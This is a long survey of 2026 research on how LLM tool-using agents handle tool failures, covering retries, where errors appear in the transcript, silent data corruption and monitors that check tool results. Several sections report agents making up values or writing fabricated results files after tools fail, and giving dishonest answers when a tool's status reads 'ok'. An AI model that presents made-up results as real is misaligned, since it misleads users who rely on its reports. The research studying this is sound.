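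Models varied widely around the medians. GPT-5 averaged 3.41 tool calls per task and solved 41.3% of the tasks, while Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 calls and solved 23.4%. Shen and colleagues also measured how often an agent's next action after a mistake was correct. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this rate fell from 29% early in a task to 10% later. For Claude Sonnet 4, it went from 40% to 57%, then 9%, then 63%, though these swings may partly reflect small numbers of errors at some stages.

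Training can apparently improve these habits. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 30.1% of the tasks after fine-tuning on examples that included failed calls followed by corrected ones, compared with 26.6% after fine-tuning on examples without errors.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison between small and frontier models, though it uses reasoning problems and no tools. Models were given a wrong solution in the prompt and asked to check it before writing their own. Averaged over four sets of contest mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 50.7% to 17.5% for GPT-OSS-20B, from 60.7% to 46.8% for GPT-OSS-120B, from 86.0% to 83.1% for GPT-5, and from 95.8% to 94.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. The wrong solutions all came from open models, and another model's mistakes may mislead GPT-5 and Gemini less than their own would.

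Cheng and colleagues showed models a wrong solution to a puzzle in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers. They told the models that the solution was wrong and warned them not to copy it, but the models' new answers were still closer in structure to the wrong solution than answers written without seeing it. Similarly, Gumaan found that instructing a model not to repeat a call left the probability of that call almost unchanged.

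A more recent study, *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026), suggests that larger coding agents rarely repeat a call exactly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus each worked on 30 Python bugs. DeepSeek made the same call twice in a row only three times, and did something different next each time. Qwen never made the same call twice in a row. These two models and a third then worked on 90 bugs in three languages, with software that monitored the agents for signs of trouble and sent them reminders or advice. The agents made three identical calls in a row in only 34 of 1,080 runs. These counts include calls that hadn't failed, so exact repeats of failed calls must be rarer still.

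The agents were more likely to hit the same error again without having changed anything in between. The software flagged this in 101 of the 1,080 runs, but a model acting as judge rejected 42 of the 154 individual alarms, so the true figure is somewhat lower. Larger agents may therefore stop repeating calls word for word before they stop persisting with a failing approach.

As with Gumaan's blocking, changing this behaviour had little effect on the final result. Yang and colleagues found that the agents fixed 101 of 270 cases without help and between 99 and 105 with it, depending on the kind of help. Repeating a call is sometimes correct, for example after a temporary fault, and some larger models do it too rarely.

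## The same error in a different part of the conversation

An agent should usually retry a call that failed because of a temporary fault. Woo and colleagues found that most of the open models they tested seldom retried when the error arrived in the usual place, but nearly always retried when the same error text appeared in a user message.

This result is a useful control for the earlier experiments. If behaviour can change while the content stays the same, a change in behaviour doesn't by itself show that the agent used the content. For example, if a researcher compared a detailed diagnosis in a new user message with a raw error in a tool result, they might credit the diagnosis with an effect that came partly from its location.

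### Four kinds of error and five forms of delivery

A chat model reads its transcript as a series of messages, each with a role. User messages come from the person, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages contain the results of tool calls. An error normally arrives in a tool message.

Woo and colleagues used four kinds of error, and the correct next action depends on the kind. For three of the four, they wrote a guidance sentence giving the correct action.

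| Kind | Example | Correct next action | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | A service is briefly unavailable | Repeat the same call | Retrying should succeed |
| Fixable | A file has moved, and the error gives its new path | Call again with the value the error names | Correct the value and call again |
| Unrecoverable | The service denies permission | Stop and tell the user | Tell the user what happened |
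| Ambiguous | A file is missing | Depends on the context | None |

They then compared five forms of delivery:

| Form | Failed call and error | Note describing the failure | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | None | None |
| C1 | Kept | None | At the end of the tool message |
| C2 | Removed | At the end of the user's request | After the note |
| C3 | Kept | In a new user message after the failure | After the note |
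| C4 | Removed | In a new user message | After the note |

For a failed flight lookup (the flight is invented), the note and guidance would be:

> Note from the tool runtime: the last attempt called flight_status with flight=QK482 and it failed with: HTTP 503 Service Unavailable
> This is a temporary failure. Retrying the same call is expected to succeed.

C2, C3 and C4 use the same note and guidance. Comparing C3 with C4 tests the effect of removing the failed call and its error, and comparing C2 with C4 tests whether putting the note in its own message matters. C1 has the same guidance but no note, so an advantage of C3 over C1 could come from repeating the error as well as from the new location. In the simple scenarios, the guidance is always the last text the model reads before it acts, so how recently the model read it can't explain the differences among the four forms.

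Because guidance tells the agent what to do, a correct action under C1 to C4 shows that the agent responded to guidance, not that it diagnosed the fault unaided. C0 tests unaided diagnosis, and so does an extra form in the first study that had C2's note without the guidance.

All the models used greedy decoding, on software that produces identical tokens whenever it receives the same request, so any difference between two forms at the same point of failure comes from the form, not from random sampling. In the second study, Woo and colleagues reran 666 conversations, and every one matched the original token for token. But greedy decoding can exaggerate an effect. If a new form raises the probability of retrying from 49% to 51%, the agent may switch from never retrying in that scenario to always retrying. The study doesn't show how large the effects would be with random sampling.

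### What the agents did next

The first study used 60 scenarios with tools that only read data, such as flight times and parcel locations. Each scenario had three versions, one with a transient error, one with a fixable error and one with an unrecoverable error. The table gives the percentage of correct next actions without guidance, first with the error in the tool message (C0), then with the error moved to the note and the failed call removed.

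| Model | Transient: tool message | Transient: note | Fixable: tool message | Fixable: note | Unrecoverable: tool message | Unrecoverable: note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 100 | 48 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 100 | 2 | 95 | 100 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 100 | 98 | 92 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 95 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
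| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33 | 100 | 38 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42 | 97 | 33 | 93 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 92 | 23 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

When the error was in the tool message, every model except Llama-3.1-8B always stopped after an unrecoverable error. For Qwen3-8B, this probably reflects a habit of giving up. It never repeated a call immediately after a transient error, and it apparently didn't retry later either, since it completed none of those tasks in the up to five turns that followed. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always called again, even after an unrecoverable error, though it did use the error text to correct the call when the error named a new value.

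When the error was in the note, five of the eight models took the right action at least 87% of the time for each of the three kinds of error, without any guidance. They must have been using the content of the errors, because they responded differently to different kinds and corrected fixable calls with the value given in the error. When the same text was in the tool message, they mostly failed to act on it. A researcher who tested only the usual format might have concluded that Qwen3-32B makes little use of error messages.

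With the note, however, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B often called a tool again when they should have stopped. Adding the guidance to the note (C2) brought both back to 100% on unrecoverable errors.

With guidance in the tool message (C1), all eight models corrected fixable errors at least 87% of the time. The effect on transient errors varied by model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 33% to 100%, but Qwen3-8B only from 0% to 8%. Under C2, with the same sentence, every model repeated the call in all 60 scenarios.

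Under C1, Qwen3-8B corrected every fixable call, so it wasn't just ignoring tool messages. It seems to have specifically avoided making the same call twice. This kind of avoidance could be overcome without removing the failed call from the transcript. In the second study, which used new scenarios, C3 kept the failed call and scored within 3 points of C2 for every model except Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B.

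### When agents should repeat the call

Five of the six models in the main experiment repeated the call in at most 37% of cases after a transient error in the tool message. Because a retry can succeed after a transient error, avoiding the failed action was often a mistake. A low repeat rate therefore does not by itself show that an agent has learned from a failure.

The same problem affects Gumaan's corrective gain, which is positive when the record of a failure makes the failed call less likely. Woo and colleagues found a positive average of about 0.5 per token in their own scenarios, probably because the failed calls, unlike Gumaan's, were sensible. But after a transient error, the right action is to repeat the call, and a positive gain means the record has made that less likely.

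Some larger and newer models also retry too rarely. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools with meaningless names and made 15% of valid calls time out at random. Claude Sonnet 5 immediately retried after 72% of these timeouts, GPT-5.4 after 47%, Gemini 3.1 Pro after 39% and GPT-OSS 20B after none. An agent that doesn't yet know what a tool does has less reason to retry it and can come back to it later. Gemini 3.1 Pro still finished every episode in this condition.

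*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces another benchmark, ToolMaze, in which chosen tools fail temporarily or permanently, with or without an error message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 77% of the tasks when nothing failed and 49% when a tool returned a temporary error. A prompt that alerted the agent to tool failures raised the 49% to 75.5%. The model could evidently recover from these errors but often didn't without the prompt.

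Retrying is not always safe, however. After a timeout, the original call may never have run, may still be running or may already have finished, so a second call could place a duplicate order. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified if the service recognises the repeated request by an identifier called an idempotency key and guarantees not to carry it out twice. It also counts a retry as justified if the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without any effect and can't take effect later. Woo and colleagues' scenarios used only tools that read data, so repeating a call did no harm, but the same guidance would be risky for a payment.

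Liu and colleagues also found that presentation alone affected the choices of stronger models. After a timeout, their agents chose from a list of possible actions. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when retrying was listed first, mainly on two of the four tasks.

### Llama models that didn't stop

Removing the failed call caused a severe problem in two Llama models. After an unrecoverable error, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases when the transcript was unchanged (C0), 2% under C2 and 100% under C3. Llama-3.1-8B never stopped under C2 or C4 and stopped in 98% of cases under C3.

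Woo and colleagues tried to stop Llama-3.1-8B from calling tools by using stronger wording. Even with the instruction "Do not call any tool again", it called a tool in all 60 scenarios. Changing the structure of the transcript worked much better. The model stopped in 41 of 60 scenarios when the transcript contained two of its own failed calls, and in 58 when it contained three. It stopped in 59 when one failed call was followed by a new user message.

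This is almost the reverse of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in Xu and Wu's experiment, where an irrelevant command led the agent to give up a repair it could have made. Llama-3.1-8B disregarded a direct instruction and responded to its own earlier calls. Perhaps the transcript looks like a new request when the failed call is removed, and the model has learned to answer new requests with a tool call. The experiments don't test this explanation, and Woo and colleagues don't claim to have found the internal mechanism.

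These two models account for nearly all of C3's average advantage over C2, which was 3.9 points among the smaller models and 5.3 among the larger ones. Without them, C3 was very slightly worse than C2 in both groups. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 2.8 points worse.

Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 points in real sessions of Qwen Code, a coding agent. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B took a correct action in 21% of cases under C0, 51% under C2 and 56% under C3. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 23%, 46% and 58%. The large gains over C0 suggest that delivery matters outside the synthetic scenarios, although the agents were right much less often than in those scenarios. The evidence that C3 is better than C2 is weak. The difference was statistically significant for the 27B model (p = 0.027), but not when responses that mixed the correct call with other calls were counted as wrong (p = 0.21).

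Another experiment supports keeping failures in the transcript. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When to Forget*, restored agents to the same point in a planning task and either kept or deleted a record of earlier failures. Always deleting it lowered the success rate from 96.3% to 73.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 95.5% to 90.1% for Qwen3-8B. However, the comparison favoured keeping the record because it used only tasks the agent had already succeeded at with its full history.

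### Why a message's role might matter

Developers often train models to give user messages more authority than tool results, which could help explain why a note works better in a user message. Other experiments confirm that role and position have effects of their own, though not always the ones developers intend.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models conflicting instructions and varied only how each instruction arrived. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed one of them followed the first. That share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points when the instructions were in separate messages. In tasks with tools and files, every model followed an operator's instruction less often when it came first in the system or developer message than when the same text came first as a labelled user message,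 even though the system or developer message is supposed to have the most authority.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to moving an error. It took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented a word-for-word copy in another role. Across 30 arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B explicitly rejected the claim 0% of the time when it appeared only in the model's reasoning, 3% when the copy was in a tool message, and 60% when it was in a user message. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the rates for tool and user messages differed by less than 4 percentage points, so tool messages may be less effective only for certain models. The study measured whether a model pointed out the error, but models often worked out the right answer without mentioning it.

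More recent models are also sensitive to the form of a correction. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 after an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning task. The agents got 66% of the remaining entries right after a user message that explained the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% after an uninformative message of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the transcript so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value itself, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The rewritten transcript was false and the wrong value was still in place, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delivery, but it does show that having the right value in the transcript is not enough.

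### Finishing the task

Woo and colleagues built C3 into an inference engine, the software that runs a model. This recovery layer uses fixed rules to recognise errors in tool messages, classify them and add the note. With the layer on, the success rate on ToolMaze's explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion.

For the smaller models, nearly all the gain came from temporary errors, where success rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. To pass these tasks in ToolMaze, an agent must call the failed tool again. When the fault is permanent, the agent passes by stopping, even though the original task is unfinished. The scores therefore come close to measuring whether the agent followed the guidance.

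The rules gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. In a separate condition, the experimenters gave the client (the program that runs the tools) the exact type of every fault, since they had inserted the faults themselves. This condition beat the layer by 16.8 points with the smaller models and 18.5 with the larger ones, even though the client put its guidance in the tool message, usually the less effective place. Correct information about more of the faults apparently outweighed the less effective placement, but the experiment didn't vary the two separately.

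The layer also helped Qwen Code when a data service refused access. With the layer, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs across two Qwen models and never wrote a results file. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B, and wrote a file of made-up results in 33% and 50% of runs, respectively. The effect on temporary faults was mixed. Qwen3-32B passed 100% of runs with the layer and 50% without it, while Qwen3-8B passed 33% with it and 50% without it. These figures are rough because there were only six tasks per model.

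The benchmark in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) mixes explicit tool errors with silently wrong results. The layer had no measurable effect on the explicit errors (−1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones), and guidance from the client with the exact kind of fault did no better. The benchmark scores the final state after a task of several turns, and correcting one action may not change that state. The rules also classified a missing tool as ambiguous and gave no guidance for it. They couldn't help with the silently wrong results, which contained no error text to detect.

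## Failures that arrive without an error message

A silent failure is the extreme form of ablation, because the agent gets no error text. If the agent still responds to the fault, it must have compared the result with something else it knows, such as the user's request or an earlier result.

A tool that fails silently still returns something, often a plausible wrong value. The agent therefore receives false information as well as no error message, so silent failures don't isolate the effect of removing the message.

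### How often agents notice

Kraishan measured the effect of silence in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (October 2026), using 24 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which Xu and Wu also used. The tasks involve simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. Each faulty trial had one of four faults:

| Fault | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
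| Timeout | A timeout error |
| Missing tool | An error saying that the tool is unavailable |
| Renamed parameter | An error saying that the call has an unknown argument |
| Silent corruption | A normal-looking result with, for example, a number shifted by 20 to 60%, an item missing from a list or a field replaced |

The corruption changed only what the agent read, not the service itself. The six models were a reasoning model and an ordinary one from each of three families (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3). There were 1,920 trials, including some without a fault. A judge model that didn't know which trials had faults read the call, its result and what the agent wrote next, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It agreed with Kraishan's own labels in 86% of the 92 trials both had labelled.

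Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with silent corruption and 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked. The rates for the three explicit errors were within half a percentage point of each other, although each error calls for a different response.

The 26.8% is necessary for interpreting the other two figures, because it shows how often agents appear to notice a problem when there is none. An agent may question a correct result that surprises it, or the judge may misread a harmless remark. Suppose these false alarms are equally common in trials with a fault, and let d be the probability that a fault gets noticed when there would have been no false alarm. For silent corruption,

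0.588 = 0.268 + (1 − 0.268) × d

which gives d = 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.88 for explicit errors. So agents probably noticed fewer than half of the silent corruptions, even though they appeared to notice 59%. This correction is rough. Kraishan measured false alarms at the midpoint of fault-free trials, while most faults came earlier, and the 95% interval for silent corruption runs from 45.7% to 71.2%.

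Asking the agents to check their results didn't help. Kraishan added a line to the two Claude models' system prompt telling them to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. The models flagged 60.6% of silent corruptions without this line and 59.6% with it. In earlier work that Kraishan cites, a short disclaimer did help models that had to accept or reject a single tool output. Checking may be harder in the middle of a task, but Kraishan tested only one instruction on two models.

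The reasoning models flagged faults 9.3 points less often than their ordinary counterparts, yet they changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Kraishan suggests that extra reasoning helps a model more with thinking of alternatives than with checking results. The way noticing was measured could also explain the difference. The measure relied on what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault and changed course without mentioning it was counted as not noticing.

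Silent corruption had almost no effect on recovery. Kraishan compared the state of the services after each trial with their state after a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched 63.3% of the time, and runs with silent corruption matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time. But this comparison covers only what the agent changed. If the agent reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user, the services end up in the right state but the user gets the wrong answer.

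### Corruption that no check could reveal

Some of the corruptions agents missed were probably impossible to catch. An agent can notice a fuel level above the tank's capacity, or an item missing from a list it saw a moment ago. But a share price that is 30% too low is still a possible price, and an agent seeing it for the first time may have nothing to compare it with.

Bayes' rule makes this more precise. If h is the transcript so far and r is the new result, the odds that r is corrupt are

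odds(corrupt | r, h) = odds(corrupt | h) × P(r | corrupt, h) / P(r | correct, h)

Suppose one result in 100 is corrupt, and a faulty tool is ten times as likely as a working one to return this particular value. The odds of corruption rise from 1:99 to 10:99, so the result is still about 91% likely to be correct, and using it may be reasonable. But a working tool would almost never return a negative price, so a result like that is almost certainly corrupt.

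When the ratio is close to 1, thinking harder about the transcript can't help. The agent needs new evidence, for example from a second call or another tool. If the fault persists and no independent source exists, the agent can't detect the corruption. Kraishan didn't sort the faults by whether an agent could have caught them, so the 58.8% doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from agents failing to check.

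### Faults that common sense could catch

ToolMaze largely avoids this problem. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write the silent faults and told it to make each one detectable by common sense or basic logic, without outside verification. Their examples include a negative price, a count of 10 beside an empty list, and the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing.

The benchmark has 400 tasks with 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults: explicit transient, explicit permanent, silent transient and silent permanent (the paper calls silent faults "implicit"). An agent can overcome a transient fault by retrying, but a permanent one requires it to use another tool, or to stop if no other tool can do the job. Zhu and colleagues count any of these valid responses as a recovery, even if the agent later fails the task. The table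 gives the average recovery rate for nine models, counting only runs that encountered the fault. The prompt warned the models that tools might fail.

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

On average, agents' recovery rate was 37 points lower for silent faults than for explicit ones. The gap was smaller for permanent faults, partly because agents seldom recovered from those even with an error message. For transient faults, the gap was 54 points, even though a simple retry works with or without an error message.

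Because these faults were meant to be obvious, the low recovery rates are better evidence than Kraishan's results that agents often fail to check what they get back. They fit the hypothesis that an agent reacts mainly to the fact that something failed, and carries on when no failure is reported. However, ToolMaze doesn't measure whether agents noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered, so some may have spotted it and not known what to do.

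The warning in the prompt raised completion rates substantially for some models. With silent transient faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.75% of the tasks without the warning and 43.25% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 5.75% to 27.75%, while MiniMax-M2.7 stayed at about 9%. So the stronger models could often catch these faults but rarely did without the warning. ToolMaze's prompt may have worked where Kraishan's instruction failed because it is more specific. It includes instructions to check that fields are present, values are reasonable and types match, and to stop if no tool can complete a step. Checking was also more likely to succeed in ToolMaze because its faults were designed to be detectable.

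### What agents do with a wrong value

An agent that accepts a wrong result may use it in later calls. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tracked such results through 327 retail tasks in which agents had to search for suitable tools among 1,665. The benchmark can replace a tool the agent needs with one that returns an error, such as "endpoint unavailable", or one that returns a wrong value without an error, such as `refund_status=tuna`. It can also offer a related tool that does something else. At least one other route to the answer always remains.

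Silent failures produced the lowest accuracy of the three kinds of replacement for every model in the comparison. Agents passed the value returned by a silent failure to a later tool in 42.2% of cases. The rate was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. Agents never used the error text from an explicit failure as a value.

The 0% doesn't show much understanding of the errors, because an agent only has to recognise that "endpoint unavailable" is an error and not, say, an order number. The 42.2% is more revealing, because agents often treated values like "tuna" as real when they appeared in the status field, even though "tuna" makes no more sense as a refund status than an error message does.

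Explicit errors didn't always make agents abandon the failed approach either. Liu and colleagues found that after a call failed, agents sometimes searched for tools that would use the information it should have provided. An agent can evidently notice that a call has failed and still not change a plan that depends on it.

In failed runs with replaced tools, Llama-3.3-70B gave a wrong value as its answer 71.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 65.9% of the time. GPT-5.4 instead said it couldn't find the answer in 80.6% of its failed runs, even though it was told in the prompt that every task had a solution.

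### Partial data and refusals

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (November 2026), Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford examined when agents give wrong answers instead of admitting failure. They tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault over 2,100 runs. A judge model compared each final answer with the correct one. The judge labelled an answer fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value, and an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

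Agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs in which a tool was set to return partial data. The rate was 15.3% when the system refused access to a file and 13.2% when a service required a login. These faults affected different tasks and calls, so Kaynar and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the same call failed each time and only its result changed:

| What the call returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
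|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A refusal | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Compared with partial data, a refusal reduced fabricated answers by 19 points and increased correct answers by almost as much, while the share of honest failures hardly changed. Every task had another route to the answer, so the refusal's main effect was apparently to make agents look for that route.

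The effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 25% of runs with partial data and in no runs with a refusal, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% of runs with a refusal.

Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying problem silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it. Repeated failed attempts seem less likely to explain the fabricated answers. Among runs with persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated answers in 7.0% of cases, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it at most once. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups faced different mixes of faults.

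"Fabrication" is a harsh word for some of these answers. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up correctly, and reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of the correct 48,750. If nothing in the result or the task showed that rows were missing, the agent couldn't have known without checking another source.

Such answers are also hard for other software to catch. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compared the agent's answer with its tools' outputs and sometimes advised the agent during the run. It reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% with partial data. Partial data triggers no error, so the monitor often did not intervene, and a total computed from incomplete rows is consistent with those rows. An instruction never to fabricate values lowered the rate from 15% to 6% after file-access refusals but left it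 at about 40% with partial data. An agent that takes the data to be complete would not recognize that its answer breaks the instruction.

But agents caught some of the gaps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, the fabrication rate with partial data rose from 38% to 52%. This suggests that some agents had been checking the results in their reasoning.

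### When the status says "ok"

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, September 2026) studied tool results that were obviously unusable. It used 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, each asking for an exact value such as an account balance. The model had to call a tool and got the same unusable result however often it retried. Two of the eight failure types had the status "error", and the other six had the status "ok".

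The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it presented an unsupported value without a warning or gave a false reason for not answering. In their main tests, they prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to base its answer on the value the tool returned. They analysed the 688 questions that the tool was designed to answer.

| Status | Result | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Server error | 0.0% |
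| Error | Timeout | 0.0% |
| OK | Cut off before the requested value | 3.5% |
| OK | No data | 8.1% |
| OK | The needed field is missing | 14.0% |
| OK | Out of date or expired | 18.6% |
| OK | A garbled value, such as `#Zx!!` | 23.3% |
| OK | `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | 45.3% |

The rate averages 0% when the result has an error status and 18.8% when it has an "ok" status. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the rate depends almost entirely on whether the result reports the failure. But the rates under "ok" range from 3.5% to 45.3%, so the content also matters a great deal. The researchers never tested the same content with both statuses. The closest comparison is probably between the two error results and the two "ok" results that contain no value (cut off or no data), where the rates differ by only 3.5 to 8.1 points.

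The highest rates came from results with something where the value should be, like "tuna" in PlanBench-XL. Sethi and colleagues count a reply such as "The current balance is #Zx!!" as a fabrication. The model failed to check the result, but such a reply is much less likely to mislead a user than an invented amount.

Truncated results led to the fewest dishonest responses in Sethi and colleagues' study, while partial data led to the most fabrication in Kaynar and colleagues' study. This is probably because the missing data was easier to notice in the truncated results. Sethi and colleagues cut the result off before the requested value, so the value was visibly missing. In Kaynar and colleagues' sales table, the remaining rows still looked like a complete table.

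Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9% when an added instruction required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. The instruction also listed the kinds of result that count as failures. An instruction to verify the result, without reporting a status, reduced dishonest responses only to 6.5%. So the model could recognise most of these failures when it had to report a status.

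However, every result in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. The researchers would also need to test the model on usable results, as Kraishan did to measure false alarms, to know whether the instruction improved its judgement or just made it report more failures.

### Adding a warning to a silent failure

If these problems arise because the agent gets no sign of the failure, adding a warning should help. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested this with a program that checks tool results. The program learns simple rules from fault-free runs, for example that a price is always positive or that the flight number in a result matches the one in the request. When a result breaks a rule, the program leaves the result unchanged and adds a warning, which the agent can ignore. The warning names the violated property and lists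 tools that could help the agent recover.

The experiment ran four models on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks, all with silent faults. The agents completed 35 of 320 runs without the warnings (10.9%) and 90 of 320 with them (28.1%). Both groups of runs already included ToolMaze's prompt about possible tool failures, so the warnings helped beyond the effect of a general alert.

The obvious explanation is that the agents finally knew something was wrong. Further experiments with two of the models suggest that the list of tools mattered more. Each condition had 114 runs, 57 per model:

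| Experiment | Condition | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| What the warning states | Names the violated property | 40 |
| | Says only that the result may be unreliable | 43 |
| When the warning appears | No warning | 26 |
| | With the faulty result | 33 |
| | With the next result that passes the check | 32 |
| Whether it lists tools | No warning | 29 |
| | Warning on every result, without a list | 30 |
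| | Warning on every result, with a list | 43 |

Naming the violated property made no detectable difference when both versions included the list of tools. Attaching the warning to the wrong result, a later one that passed the check, also made no detectable difference. Removing the list eliminated the gain. These experiments could easily have missed differences of less than about 18 points, so they don't prove that the diagnosis was useless.

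In the experiment with the list, warnings appeared on every result, good or bad, so the agent couldn't use them to identify which one was wrong. Panthi and Abdelfattah didn't test a warning that appeared only with faulty results and had no list, so such a warning might still help.

The agents may have done better without understanding the fault, as with Ray and Goyal's list of allowed commands. But they didn't follow the list of substitutes blindly. In the main experiment, the next call after a warning went to a listed substitute 48.6% of the time, to some other tool 33.5%, and to the failed tool again 14.0%.

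The program has the same limits as any check of a result against expectations. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested it on eight types of fault, which someone who hadn't seen the program's rules wrote based on published reports of real incidents. It caught about 46% of these faults. With one of the models, it caught 25 of 30 faults that affected structured values, but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text and none of the 8 truncated results.

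The warnings didn't change how many tasks the agents completed in this test, partly because the agents completed about two-thirds of them even without warnings. In the runs without warnings, agents repeated corrupted text in a later tool call or the final answer in at least 27 of the 122 cases where the researchers could trace it. The benchmark still counted 17 of those 27 runs as successful.

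## Telling the agent the opposite of what happened

A silent failure gives an agent a false picture of the world, which usually makes it do worse. But in *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026), an agent trying to open a mechanical puzzle succeeded almost three times as often when 40% of the reports on its actions were the opposite of what had happened.

### The lockbox

The puzzle, called a lockbox, is a wooden panel with four moving parts, or joints: two sliding bars and two rotating handles. Each joint has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent has to pull the leftmost handle, the target. It doesn't know which joints lock which others, so it has to infer this from which moves succeed.

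*A Biologically Inspired Design Principle for Building Robust Robotic Systems* (Li, Zenkri and colleagues, 2024) describes the possible dependencies in an earlier version. One joint can lock another, or several joints can together lock one. In the hardest kind, a joint locks a different part in each of its two positions, so freeing one part locks the other.

In a simpler, invented example, joints A, B and C and a target T all start in position 0. A and C can always move. B can move only when A is in position 1, and T can move only when B is in position 1.

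| Move | Truthful report | What the agent can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Try T | Did not move | T is locked while A, B and C are all at 0 |
| 2. Try B | Did not move | B is locked in the same arrangement |
| 3. Try C | Moved | C is free, and is now at 1 |
| 4. Try T | Did not move | Moving C was not enough to free T |
| 5. Try B | Did not move | Moving C was not enough to free B |
| 6. Try A | Moved | A is free, and is now at 1 |
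| 7. Try B | Moved | Only A has changed since move 5, so A was locking B |
| 8. Try T | Moved | The box is open |

Each time the agent tries T and gets "did not move", it can rule out one of the eight possible arrangements of A, B and C. It also learns that trying T again is pointless until some other joint has moved. The agent can work out what A does from the success at move 7 only because it remembers the failure at move 5.

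### Camera images and exact descriptions

In the physical experiment, OpenAI's o1 chose a joint, a robot arm tried to move it, and o1 received a new observation. Zenkri and Brock ran ten trials with each of three types of input: ordinary camera images, images with added depth information, and an exact written description of every joint's position. Each trial allowed up to 20 moves.

They report that o1 did best with ordinary images and worst with exact descriptions, but only its speed differed. It opened the lockbox in eight of ten trials with every type of input. All eight successes came within 11 moves with ordinary images and within 15 with exact descriptions, and the results with depth images mostly fell in between.

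Zenkri and Brock also counted how often o1 misjudged what its action had done. On average, it was wrong on 21.7% of steps with ordinary images, 26.8% with depth images and 4.9% with exact descriptions, where it only had to compare two lists of positions. They suspected that the misreadings were somehow helping. The evidence is thin, since they ran only ten trials per input, and depth images caused more misreadings than ordinary images without making o1 faster. Images might also help because they show how the parts are arranged.

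### Reversing the reports

Zenkri and Brock used a simulation to control the errors directly. The agent, now GPT-4o, received only written descriptions. With a fixed probability, the simulation reported the opposite of what the agent's last action had done, so a joint that had stayed put appeared to have moved, or the reverse. The false reports did not change the lockbox itself. Zenkri and Brock tested probabilities from 0% to 60% in steps of 10 points, with 30 trials at each level.

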